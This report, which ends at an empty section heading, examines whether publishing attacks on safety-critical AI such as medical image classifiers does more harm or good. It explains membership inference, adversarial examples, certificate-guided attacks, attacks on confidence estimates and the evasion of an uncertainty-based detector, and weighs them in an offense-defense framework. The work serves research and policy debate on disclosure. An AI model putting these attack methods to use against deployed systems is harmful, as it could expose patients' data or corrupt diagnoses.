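# The dual-use risk of publishing attacks on the robustness and privacy of safety-critical AI systems

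## What is the worry about publishing attacks on AI systems?

Much research on machine learning security is dual-use, meaning that its results can be used both to protect and to harm. Researchers look for ways to make AI systems give wrong answers or leak their training data, and they publish what they find. Both the people who maintain these systems and the people who want to attack them can use the findings. In this report, "attack knowledge" means any published insight, measurement, method or code that shows how to make a system fail or leak data. The dispute over publishing it is sharpest for safety-critical systems, such as driving systems, medical devices and diagnostic software, because their failure can kill or injure people.

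A hospital might use a model to classify chest X-rays. A clinician submits an image, and the model returns a prediction, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia. The hospital trained the model on its own patients' records and wants three things from it besides accuracy. People who can see the predictions should not be able to work out whose records were used in training. A slight alteration to an image should not change the diagnosis. The model should also flag uncertain predictions so that a radiologist can check them.

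### Keeping patients' records private

The standard test of the first property is membership inference, an attack to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe it as a game with two possible worlds. In one, the hospital trained its model on a dataset that includes a certain patient, and in the other, it trained on the same dataset without her. An attacker who does not know which world he is in queries the model and guesses. The better he can guess, the more the model leaks about her. He can do better than chance because models tend to be a little more confident about records they were trained on than about new ones.

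Membership sounds like a harmless thing to learn, and for a model trained on the general population it may be. For a model trained only on cancer patients, membership is a diagnosis. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, make that point and then measure the risk patient by patient, across seven clinical datasets, with 200 models for each. Their score is the probability that a model trained on a record is more confident about it than a model that never saw it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is certainty. Averaged over everyone, the attacks looked barely better than guessing. For a small group of patients they succeeded almost every time. On a dermatology dataset, a small network left nobody with a score of 0.95 or more, while a large one left about one in ten. (That dataset has no patient identifiers, so the researchers counted each image as a separate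 patient.)

The main defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence what a model reveals. Formally, a training procedure $M$ satisfies it if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for every set of outcomes $S$. One such outcome might be "the model reports over 90% confidence on this patient's scan". In words: the probability of that outcome with her record in the data is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability without it, plus a small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, her record can make the outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. With $\varepsilon = 8$ the permitted factor is nearly 3,000, so a guarantee with a large $\varepsilon$ does not promise much on paper. Developers usually obtain the guarantee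 by capping each record's pull on every training step and adding random noise.

When Knolle and colleagues trained models this way, attack success fell as $\varepsilon$ shrank. At $\varepsilon = 1$, attack success against a few patients still exceeded the limit the guarantee implied. The guarantee covered single records, and many patients had contributed several.

### Resisting altered images

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Robustness here means how well a model keeps giving correct answers on such inputs. To make one from an image, the attacker searches very similar images for the one on which the model errs most.

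In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked pathology foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that turn images of tissue into features for later diagnosis. One fixed, faint noise pattern cut the accuracy of the model they had built it on from about 97% to 12%. The same pattern cut the accuracy of a second model, Virchow2, from 97% to 26%, although they had built it without access to Virchow2. The effect was smaller in a system that answers diagnostic questions about whole slides, where a pattern built in the same way lowered overall accuracy from 54% to 49%. An attacker would also have to get the pattern into the image before the classifier receives it.

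Adversarial training, the usual countermeasure, helps partly. The developer runs the attacker's search during training and teaches the model the correct answers for the worst altered images it finds. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites tests in which tiny perturbations reduced accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. It concludes that adversarial training rarely restores the original performance and often reduces overall accuracy.

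Adversarial training also proves nothing about attacks the developer did not try. A robustness certificate proves that changing an input by less than a stated amount cannot alter the model's answer, but it does not cover larger changes. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that certificates traditionally cover one input and one prediction, whereas the danger from a robot depends on its whole path, along which small errors can add up. Traditional certificates are better suited to a single X-ray.

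### Signalling uncertainty

For the third property, the hospital can have its classifier return a prediction set, which is a group of possible answers built to contain the true one with a stated probability. A larger set signals more uncertainty. A clear image might yield only "pneumonia", while an unclear one might yield "pneumonia, oedema or atelectasis". *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene* describes a classifier for inherited retinal disease that already gives its output in this form.

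Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, sets out the most popular construction, conformal prediction. The developer takes cases with known diagnoses that the model did not train on and scores how badly the true label fits the model's output in each. From those scores comes a threshold, and for a new image the set includes every label that fits better than the threshold. The coverage guarantee is then

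$$\Pr[y\in C(x)]\;\ge\;1-\alpha,$$

where $C(x)$ is the set for image $x$, $y$ is the true diagnosis and $\alpha$ is the error rate the developer chose. At $\alpha = 5\%$ the true diagnosis lands in the set at least 95% of the time. The guarantee is an average over patients, and it assumes that new cases resemble the ones behind the threshold. An image that somebody has tampered with breaks that assumption.

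The hospital cannot maximize all three properties at once, because methods that strengthen one often weaken another. Attackers can also use the research that identifies these conflicts.

### The argument and the usual reply

The case against publishing runs like this:

1. A published attack reveals where a system is weak.
2. Some of the people who read it are hostile.
3. When a safety-critical system fails, people can get hurt.
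4. So publishing the attack can cause harm.

The first premise is true almost by definition. Wang and colleagues give an example of the third, an attack that could lead a model to classify a malignant tumour as benign, which is most dangerous where no human expert checks the result. A privacy leak causes no physical injury, so "hurt" has to include harms such as an employer or insurer learning of a cancer diagnosis. The second premise has the least support. Knolle and colleagues note that medical data are a key target for cybercriminals, which establishes a motive but doesn't show that those criminals read machine learning papers.

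The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weak because it shows only that harm can occur. It doesn't establish how likely or how large the harm would be, or whether the attacker would have had the knowledge anyway (known as counterfactual possession). The same premises hold for almost any publication about a lock, a drug or a bridge.

Researchers usually reply that defenders need the same knowledge. If the hospital's engineers had tested their classifier in the customary way, by averaging attack success over all records, they might well have concluded that it was safe and left exposed the handful of patients whom an attacker could pick out. A published attack study showed that this was the wrong test. Wang and colleagues similarly call their work "ethical hacking" meant to help others build and assess more robust models. Public bodies act on the same view. The US National Institute of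 Standards and Technology's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), for example, catalogues attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, alongside mitigations.

The reply refutes none of the three premises. It adds a benefit to weigh against the harm, and the size of that benefit depends on whether defenders can use what they learn, which they can't always do. Wang and colleagues found that a smoothing filter restored much of the accuracy lost to their own noise pattern, but it blurred the tissue more than a pathologist could accept. They then built a version of the attack that got past the filter.

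Defensive results can be dual-use as well. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), a theoretical paper, says in its ethics statement that more robust classifiers are welcome in autonomous vehicles but make it harder for people to evade face recognition.

### How authors put it

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist that includes a question on broader impacts. The answer in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) is an unusually clear example, because the paper's attack and audit are the same computation.

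Michel and colleagues start from the fact that developers update models and release them in versions. Suppose a hospital publishes the average of some measurement over all its patients so far, and republishes it after each new batch of ten. After ten releases, an attacker who sees only the last average is looking for one patient among a hundred. If the patient joined in batch five, an attacker who kept the earlier releases can multiply the fifth average by five and subtract four times the fourth average to get the exact mean of batch five. The attacker is then looking for one patient among ten, however many releases follow. Michel and colleagues prove that only this before-and-after comparison matters for averages, and they apply the idea to trained models by comparing the model's parameters, or its error on the target record, just before and just after the update in question.

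An auditor turns the attack into a measurement as follows. She plants a record in the training data in some runs and leaves it out in others, lets the attack guess each time, and counts two kinds of error: false alarms, at a rate $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ of prediction sets), and misses, at a rate $\beta$. If the training procedure really satisfies differential privacy, no attack can make both rates small, and so the observed errors imply a minimum for $\varepsilon$:

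$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\log\frac{1-\delta-\alpha}{\beta}.$$

An attack that errs 5% of the time in each direction implies an $\varepsilon$ of at least about 2.9. If the developer had advertised $\varepsilon = 1$, a bug or a faulty proof would have made that claim wrong. In practice, the auditor has only a finite number of runs, so she uses cautious upper estimates of the two error rates. A stronger attack makes the audit stricter by raising the minimum $\varepsilon$. On a standard set of clothing images, with models trained at $\varepsilon = 8$, the new attack gave higher minimums than an existing attack that used only the final model.

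Michel and colleagues say in their broader-impacts answer that tighter audits help hold developers to account for their privacy claims. They concede that the same attacks "could amplify membership inference on undefended models", but say that their focus on mechanisms with formal guarantees limits this risk.

The concession is candid, but the claim about bounds is hard to accept. The paper's focus does not restrict how readers use the method, and in its own experiments the attack worked best on models trained without privacy noise. Other details in the paper do point to real limits on misuse. The attacker must already have the target's record and access to the successive versions of the model, and does best when he knows which update added the record, which a subscription date could reveal. An attacker with a particular victim in mind also cannot choose the most exposed of a thousand candidate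 records, as the auditor can.

### What exactly gets published

"Publishing an attack" covers at least five acts, each with a different risk. The study by Knolle and colleagues includes all of them.

| Level of detail | In the study by Knolle and colleagues | What a hostile reader still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| General insight | Average scores hide a few patients who are almost fully exposed | A method, a model to attack, the victim's record |
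| Measurement | Larger models expose far more patients | The same, though he now knows which models to prefer |
| Method | A way to adapt existing attacks to models that report several diseases at once | Programming skill, a comparison model, access, the record |
| Code | A public software repository | A comparison model, access, the record |
| Working attack on a named product | Attacks on two chest X-ray models from the open-source library TorchXRayVision | The record |

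Each step down the table reduces the labour or skill an attacker needs, so people tend to treat the bottom row as the dangerous one. In this study, the two attacks in that row were fairly mild. They needed one ready-made comparison model and no specialised hardware, but they scored only 0.61 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Members and non-members also came from different hospitals, so the scores may partly reflect the hospital rather than membership. The targets were open research models whose training data other researchers can obtain. Using the same code against a commercial product with a confidential patient list would be more serious.

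The levels can also overlap. The noise pattern of Wang and colleagues worked on models that were not used to design it. One of these was KimiaNet, an older type of network, whose accuracy on one dataset fell from 93% to 47%. Someone who released the pattern as a file would be publishing a working attack on products that the paper never names, and the makers of those products would have no particular reason to read the paper.

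## What can an attacker learn from trade-offs between privacy, robustness and uncertainty?

Suppose the hospital announces that it has hardened its X-ray classifier against altered images. A reader who knows the research on trade-offs can guess that the classifier may now leak more about the patients whose scans trained it. Such research can therefore help attackers infer a weakness that a developer is unlikely to disclose from a defence that she is likely to advertise. The inference is of little use to an attacker if the trade-off often fails to hold, or if the effect is too small to exploit.

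### Adversarial training and membership inference

In adversarial training, the developer wants the answer to stay right across a small neighbourhood of each image, so she looks for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is an image with true label $y$, $S$ is the set of alterations she wants to resist, and $L$ measures the model's error. She would like to protect the neighbourhoods of future patients' images, but she only has the training images. As Strobel and Shokri explain, the method can therefore enforce the condition only around those, and so each of them shapes the model more than it would in ordinary training. A model that depends more on a record gives more away about it. The protected patch around each training image is also a pattern that an attacker can look for.

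Song, Shokri and Mittal ran the classic test in 2019, using membership inference to attack models trained with six defences against adversarial examples. According to Cresswell, the attack was more successful against all six than against the same model without a defence. Strobel and Shokri reprinted the results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and wrote in 2022 that the whole current generation of training-based defences seemed to have this problem. In these simple attacks, the attacker compares a signal, such as the model's error on a record, with a threshold and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below it.

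This is good evidence about six defences but weaker evidence about adversarial training in general. In 2020 Hayes proved that an adversarially trained model can be either more or less exposed to membership inference than an ordinary one, depending on the size of the alterations and the number of training records. Strobel and Shokri also say that nobody has shown that the conflict is fundamental, and that a method might still achieve robustness, accuracy and privacy together. An attacker who reads that a product is adversarially trained has a reason to try membership inference on it, but can't be sure it will work.

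Cresswell describes why differential privacy, the obvious remedy, is awkward to add to adversarial training. Adversarial training feeds the model several altered copies of each record, while differential privacy has to limit the record's total influence, so the developer must account for every copy. Differentially private training is also slow already, because it processes each record separately, and the copies multiply the computing time. Developers thus have a practical reason to settle for one protection, which would help an attacker.

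### From attack accuracy to belief about one patient

Researchers usually test membership inference on equal numbers of members and non-members, so a blind guess is right half the time. Real attackers rarely start from even odds. What an attacker should believe after the attack says "member" follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\Pr[\text{attack says yes}\mid\text{member}]}{\Pr[\text{attack says yes}\mid\text{non-member}]}.$$

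The most exposed skin images in the study by Knolle and colleagues have a score of 0.95. This score compares models trained with and without the record, so we have to convert it to get an attacker's accuracy. If the model's confidence follows a bell curve in each case, and the two curves are equally wide, a score of 0.95 means their centres are about 2.3 standard deviations apart. An attacker who sets his threshold halfway between them is then right about 88% of the time, for members and non-members alike. Under the same assumptions, 0.65, the better of the two scores against the chest X-ray models, converts to an accuracy of about 61%.

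| Published score | Accuracy at even odds | Belief after a "yes", starting from 50% | Belief after a "yes", starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (chest X-ray model) | 61% | 61% | 1.6% |
| 0.95 (most exposed skin images) | 88% | 88% | 7% |

The 7% is consistent with an accuracy of 88% because non-members far outnumber members. Of 10,000 people who each have a 1% chance of being in the dataset, 100 are members. The attack flags 88 of them, along with about 1,190 of the 9,900 others, so only about 7% of the people it flags are members.

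An attacker who starts from a 1% belief that a candidate is a member can do better by demanding stronger evidence. With the same two curves, he could raise his threshold until he wrongly flags only 1% of non-members and still catch half of the members. A "yes" would then raise his belief from 1% to 34%. The false-alarm rate therefore matters far more to an attacker who tests many candidates than the accuracy at even odds, and a paper that reports only the accuracy omits that rate.

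The prior comes from outside the model. Someone who already knows that a colleague attended the hospital's skin clinic during the right year might start near 50%, while someone working through a list of names would start at 1% or well below it. A defence that raises attack accuracy by a few points changes little for the person with the list. For the colleague, even the 88% attack mostly strengthens an already well-founded suspicion.

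### Private training and robustness

The conflict can run the other way too. To train with differential privacy, the developer first computes a gradient for each record in a batch, which is a list of the small parameter changes that would most reduce the model's error on that record. If a gradient $g_i$ is longer than a chosen limit $C$, she shrinks it to length $C$, a step known as clipping. She then adds random noise to the sum and updates the model with the average over the $b$ records:

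$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b}g_i\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

The noise is proportional to $C$, so for a fixed number of training steps, the strength of the guarantee depends on $\sigma$, not on $C$.

*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) compares private and ordinary training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On unaltered digits, the private model was only 2.6 percentage points less accurate. When an attacker could change every pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range, the ordinary model still got 80.4% of the digits right and the private one 60.9%. With changes two or three times as large, both models' accuracy collapsed, and the gap shrank to about six points and then to less than one. An attacker who can make only small changes therefore gains the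 most from the private model's weakness.

The likely reason is that private training changes how a classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each answer. Tursynbek and colleagues found that the boundaries between regions were more sharply curved after private training, and closer to the test images. The average distance from a digit to the nearest boundary fell by about 16%, so a smaller alteration could move the digit across it. The private model was also less robust to changes that involve no attacker. When the digits were brightened, its accuracy fell to 27.6%, compared with 96.7% for the ordinary model.

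In some settings, however, privacy appeared to improve robustness. When Tursynbek and colleagues raised $C$ to large values, accuracy under strong attack rose again, and they took this as a sign that privacy and robustness need not conflict. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, attributed the effect to gradient masking. The attack follows the model's gradient with respect to the image towards a wrong answer. In the private models with a large $C$, most of these gradients were zero and the rest were enormous, so the attack had nothing useful to follow, even though adversarial examples still existed.

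To show this, Boenisch and colleagues switched to the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's final answers. They ran it on two small networks, a version of LeNet and one of their own design. The table gives the share of digits on which the attack succeeded under a smaller and a larger limit on how much it could alter each digit.

| Training | LeNet, smaller change | LeNet, larger change | Own network, smaller change | Own network, larger change |
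|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5% | 79.4% | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| Private, $\sigma=1.3$, $C=1$ | 38.5% | 75.7% | 21.6% | 70.9% |
| Private, $\sigma=1.3$, $C=10$ | 57.2% | 89.3% | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| Private, $\sigma=2$, $C=10$ | 65.2% | 94.7% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Private, $\sigma=3$, $C=10$ | 91.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% | 100.0% |

On their own network with $\sigma=2$ and $C=10$, the gradient-following attack stalled well short of full success, but the Boundary Attack fooled the same model on 98.3% of digits. A hospital that tested such a model only with the usual gradient-following attack would have thought it robust.

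In the second row, with $C=1$ and the larger alteration, both private networks resisted the attack better than their ordinary counterparts. Gradient masking can't explain this because the Boundary Attack does not use gradients. The second and third rows differ only in $C$, so they carry the same formal privacy guarantee, but the success rate on the researchers' own network was 21.6% in one and 86.9% in the other. Much of the damage to robustness in these experiments therefore came from the choice of $C$, which did not improve the privacy guarantee.

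Boenisch and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack succeeded 19.1% of the time against the ordinary network and 95.3% of the time against a private one with $\sigma=2$ and $C=5$. Cresswell's review misreports this as private training raising the success of *membership inference* from 19% to 95%. Boenisch and colleagues report no membership inference experiments. The 19% figure should have raised suspicion, because a membership attack with that accuracy on a balanced test would be much worse than tossing a coin. The private model behind the 95% figure was also one of three that Boenisch and colleagues had deliberately tuned to produce gradient masking, so it is a poor guide to private training in general.

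The error matters for the debate on publication because anyone who believed it would conclude that differential privacy helps attackers find out who was in the data, when it limits their ability to do so. A hospital might then drop a useful defence.

A hostile reader of the correct version learns that a private model may not be robust even if it scores well against gradient-following attacks, and that an attack using only the model's answers may succeed. Boenisch and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made on one private model fooled other private models more often than examples made on an ordinary model did. An attacker without access to the hospital's private classifier would therefore do better to practise on a private model of his own. All of these results come from small networks and digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and how far they carry over to a large network that classifies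 X-rays is an open question.

### Defences against image reconstruction

Membership inference reveals only whether a record was in the training data, whereas an image reconstruction attack, also called model inversion, tries to recover a picture. Given full access to a face recogniser, the attacker searches for an image that the model strongly associates with one of the people it was trained on. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested seven defences against such attacks, and then whether the defended models could withstand tiny alterations to their inputs. They measured leakage by giving the reconstructions to a separate recogniser and counting how often its top prediction was the right person.

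These results are for one large network and one set of celebrity faces. The first three defences are meant to limit how much information the model holds about the training images, and the other four to disrupt the attacker's search.

| Defence | Reconstructions recognised | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.8% | 84.7% |
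| MID | 39.1% | 95.0% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 88.6% | 74.4% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3% | 86.9% | 72.1% |
| NegLS | 16.0% | 90.6% | 76.9% |

Among BiDO, MID and TL-DMI, less leakage goes with less robustness. Torp and colleagues attribute this to what researchers on adversarial examples call non-robust features. A network can recognise a person by the shape of her face, or by faint textures that happen to occur in photographs of her. These textures also identify her in new photographs, but people cannot see them and a tiny alteration can fake them. If a model relies on them, a reconstruction shows no recognisable face, but the model is easy to fool.

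To test whether this was a cause, they built a training method that rewards non-robust features, the reverse of adversarial training. They trained ten networks and randomly assigned half of them to the new method. The share of recognised reconstructions was 84% without it and 6.5% with it. This is the best evidence in the paper because the experiment changes the supposed cause directly.

Torp and colleagues report that robustness predicts leakage almost perfectly, but this general claim deserves more caution. Their regression fits five coefficients to 18 models, and a close fit is not hard to get with so few models. On a second set of faces, the same large network leaked more with MID than with BiDO (47.4% against 36.2%) even though it was less robust (54.2% against 59.0%). Torp and colleagues also say that the pattern does not hold for the defences that disrupt the search. NegLS had the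 lowest leakage in the table and kept most of its robustness.

The altered images in the table also differ from the originals by at most 0.0005 of the brightness range. This is about an eighth of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary photo file, so saving the picture would erase the alteration. With alterations of the customary size, about eight levels, accuracy was at or near zero for every model, defended or not. An attacker who has to deliver the altered picture as an ordinary file therefore gains almost nothing from knowing which defence the developer chose.

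Torp and colleagues also distinguish reconstruction from memorization. Their results seem at first to contradict the earlier account of adversarial training. They randomly shuffled the labels of the training images, so the network could only memorize the images. It did, and reconstruction failed. Then they deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every image before training, and the separate recogniser still identified 59% of the reconstructions, against 63% for an undefended model of about the same accuracy. Heavy dependence on individual images was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for this kind of leak.

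These findings do not contradict each other, because the two attacks target different information. Reconstruction recovers what is typical of a person across many photographs. Membership inference detects traces of a single record, so it should work well against a network that has memorised its training images. A hospital that has stopped one attack therefore cannot assume it has stopped the other, and an attacker who meets a defence against reconstruction still has reason to try membership inference.

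### Prediction sets and privacy

A developer can also leak information by reporting uncertainty. If the hospital's classifier returns a set of possible diagnoses, the size of the set reveals something about the model's confidence, even if the product hides the percentages. Models tend to be more confident about their training records, so the sets for patients in the training data would tend to be smaller. Cresswell reports that Zhu and colleagues built membership attacks that use prediction sets, and that these succeeded more often than attacks without them. He calls this a proof of concept and gives no figures for the improvement.

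The sets also depend on a second group of patients, whose cases the developer used to choose the threshold. If there are 99 of them and she wants an error rate of 5%, conformal prediction requires sorting their scores from best to worst fit and using the 95th as the threshold. The threshold is then one patient's actual score, and removing a patient can shift it. Differential privacy in training does not protect these patients, because their records were not in the training data.

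The developer can protect them by choosing the threshold with a differentially private method, which adds noise. To keep the promised coverage despite the noise, she has to set a more generous threshold, which makes the sets larger. According to Cresswell, the sets also grow because clipping during private training distorts the model's confidence, and because adversarial training makes the model less certain even about unaltered images. A hospital that protects its patients' privacy and makes its classifier more robust may therefore show radiologists longer lists of diagnoses, although in experiments people make more accurate decisions with shorter ones. An attacker learns only that the sets are worth collecting and that a separate group of patients may have weaker protection than the advertised guarantee suggests.

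### Robustness certificates and the search for smaller alterations

A robustness certificate gives the amount an image can change before the model's answer might change, which is useful to an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that uses this information.

Their main target was randomized smoothing, a common way to produce certificates. The system makes many noisy copies of an image, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the alteration it can rule out. If $p_1$ is a cautious estimate of the winner's share and $p_2$ of the runner-up's, the certified radius is

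$$r=\frac{s}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big),$$

where $s$ is the spread of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. With $s=0.5$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, $r$ is about 0.64. No alteration with a total size below 0.64 can change the answer.

The certificate helps the attacker in two ways. First, he can skip the certified zone when searching for an adversarial example, because it contains none. Second, the system certifies wrong answers as well as right ones, so every image within the certified radius of an adversarial example gets the same wrong answer. Once he has found such an example, he can move back towards the original image by that distance and keep the wrong answer, which makes the alteration smaller and harder to detect.

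On CIFAR-10, with $s=0.5$, the attack succeeded on 91% of images with a median alteration of 0.83. The best established attack in the comparison succeeded on 92%, with a median of 0.92. In a contest of five attacks on the same images, the new one found the smallest alteration 87% of the time. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the median alteration was 1.14 against 2.05, and the attack took 4.5 seconds where the older one took 51. But it also succeeded less often there, on 63% of images against 82%. Cullen and colleagues compute the medians over successful attacks only, so part of the ImageNet advantage may come from failing on the harder images. (For the higher noise level on ImageNet, the paper's text and its table also disagree on how often the new attack found the smallest alteration: 54% in one, 63% in the other.)

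The attack works outside the certified zone, where the developer promised nothing, so it does not falsify a certificate. The gain on the small photographs is about a tenth of the alteration's size. An attacker can still use this gain if they can compute gradients through the model and know or can estimate the noise level.

Hiding the certificate would not stop the attacker, because he could recompute it from the vote shares with the formula above. Cullen and colleagues conclude that developers should release only the predicted label. That would protect the hospital's model against this attack, but clinicians would no longer see the "78% chance of pneumonia" that tells them how sure the model is.

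### Attacks on confidence alone

Some attackers may prefer to change how confident the model seems without changing its diagnosis. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, describe a classifier whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95% to 99.5% when it could decline the fifth of the images about which it was least confident. The hospital relies on the same effect when it sends uncertain scans to a radiologist.

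That only works if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. A model's confidence usually reflects how far an image lies from the boundary with another answer. The attack moves correctly classified images towards the boundary and misclassified ones away from it, without moving any across, so the answers stay the same but their ranking by confidence changes. In the strongest version that Galil and El-Yaniv tested on EfficientNet, a widely used image classifier, about 20% of the model's most confident predictions were wrong. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would not notice the attack. The changes to each image can also be smaller than in an ordinary attack, which has to move the image across the boundary.

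Unusually, though, the attacker needs the true diagnosis, because which way he should push an image depends on whether the model's answer is right. Galil and El-Yaniv name this as a weakness for large-scale attacks.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, describe an overconfidence attack, which lowers a model's uncertainty whether its answer is right or wrong. The attacker therefore does not need to know the right answer. The harm comes from the answers that the model would have got wrong anyway, because nobody now checks them. Their example is a system that estimates the size of a crowd for the police. In bad light it undercounts, but it would normally also report a wide margin of error. If an attacker has narrowed that margin, the officers trust the low count. An underconfidence attack makes every answer look doubtful, so that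 doctors, for example, waste time on routine scans or stop using the tool. Ledda and colleagues define both attacks but carry out only the overconfidence attack.

Cresswell notes that an attacker can alter an image so that the prediction set leaves out the true diagnosis, or includes it among so many others that the set is no help.

Adversarial examples often raise a model's uncertainty, so developers once hoped to use uncertainty to detect them. Ledda and colleagues describe one such detector, which caught 96% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A later attack that also kept the measured uncertainty low evaded the detector 98% of the time, though it needed notably larger alterations.

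### Findings an attacker can act on

An attacker can learn a method from the certificate-guided attack and the attacks on confidence, and Cullen and colleagues also released their code. The attacker would not have to invent anything, but would still need a way to get an altered image into the system, and either the model itself or a stand-in close enough to practise on. The work on gradient masking helps an attacker nearly as directly. It shows that an existing attack can succeed where a more popular one fails, though it contains no new attack and an attacker could have found this out by trying both.

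The findings on adversarial training, non-robust features and prediction sets mostly help an attacker guess which products to try membership inference on and which outputs to save. They do not give him the target's record, access to the model or a good prior. With a prior of 1%, even a strong attack is probably wrong about any one patient it identifies as part of the training data.

An attacker also cannot assume that a private model is fragile. That assumption would have been roughly right for the digit classifiers with $C=10$ but often wrong for those with $C=1$, and an outsider usually has no way to see which value the developer chose.

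## What decides whether publication helps attackers or defenders more?

The hospital's engineers can read everything an attacker can, so the effect of a publication depends on which side can do more with it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine this. The paper responds to a dispute about a language model, and some of its conclusions fit text generators better than attacks on an X-ray classifier.

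### The GPT-2 dispute

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the trained weights (the numbers that make a model work) of the larger versions. It feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a software's maker about a flaw before telling the public.

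OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, and published the code. They reasoned that malicious people could easily build their own, that defenders need to study the attack, and that secrecy is a poor form of protection. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected to OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said the dangers were real and were a reason for openness. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding the original was futile.

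Shevlane and Dafoe object that the field borrowed conclusions from software security along with its vocabulary. They agree that publishing software flaws often improves security, but they argue that this is due to particular facts about software, and that someone has to check whether those facts hold elsewhere.

### The attackers' side

A release helps only those attackers who would not otherwise have had the knowledge. Some would have worked it out themselves or learned it from other attackers, so Shevlane and Dafoe's framework starts with "counterfactual possession", meaning whether attackers would have gained the knowledge anyway. They warn against judging this by the most capable attacker. A state's disinformation unit may employ people who could reproduce a language model unaided, but many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power.

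Attackers must also be able to use what they read. This depends on whether they follow and understand research, how much they must add to the published material, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge into attacks. For example, robustness certificates can guide an attacker's search for an attack.

The people best able to apply a result are often the most likely to have discovered it without help, and many of those who could never have discovered it can't apply it either. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expect publication to matter most to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability between these two groups. If, out of 100 would-be attackers, 10 could discover a technique alone, 10 could apply it but not discover it, and 80 could do neither, publication would make a difference only to the second group.

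The zone extends upwards when hardly anyone could discover the result, and downwards when using it takes little skill. Different parts of a paper also help different people. An original insight matters most to strong researchers who had nearly found it themselves. Code matters more to weaker researchers, because experts could rewrite it from the paper, and trained weights matter to people who can't afford the computing. A ready-made noise pattern like the one Wang and colleagues built would extend the zone far downwards, because using it takes no machine learning skill.

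### The defenders' side

How much a publication helps defenders also depends on whether they would have had the result anyway and whether they can use it. A publication can give them an insight they need for a fix, or just warn them, but it does little good if they already knew. Shevlane and Dafoe think a large technology company is often the party most likely to have reached the insight independently. A hospital is less likely to know already, so it has more to gain, but it may need code and a ready-made test before it can use a paper.

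Defenders also depend on conditions that attackers can ignore. Somebody has to work on the problem, and a solution has to exist. There may be none if the flaw lies in the system's foundations, if defenders can't detect the attack, or if the attack overwhelms any defence. The solution then has to reach the systems at risk, at a price their owners will pay.

Software does well on all of these points. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update delivers it. Locks do badly. In 2003 Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to an office or apartment building could derive the master key that opens every door. He knew of no complete remedy except giving up the master key, which owners would have had to do building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the attack, though publishing was normal in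 his own field, computer security. Publishing knowledge of uranium enrichment is even worse for defenders, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone protect people from a nuclear explosion.

### Pits, minefields and repeated attacks

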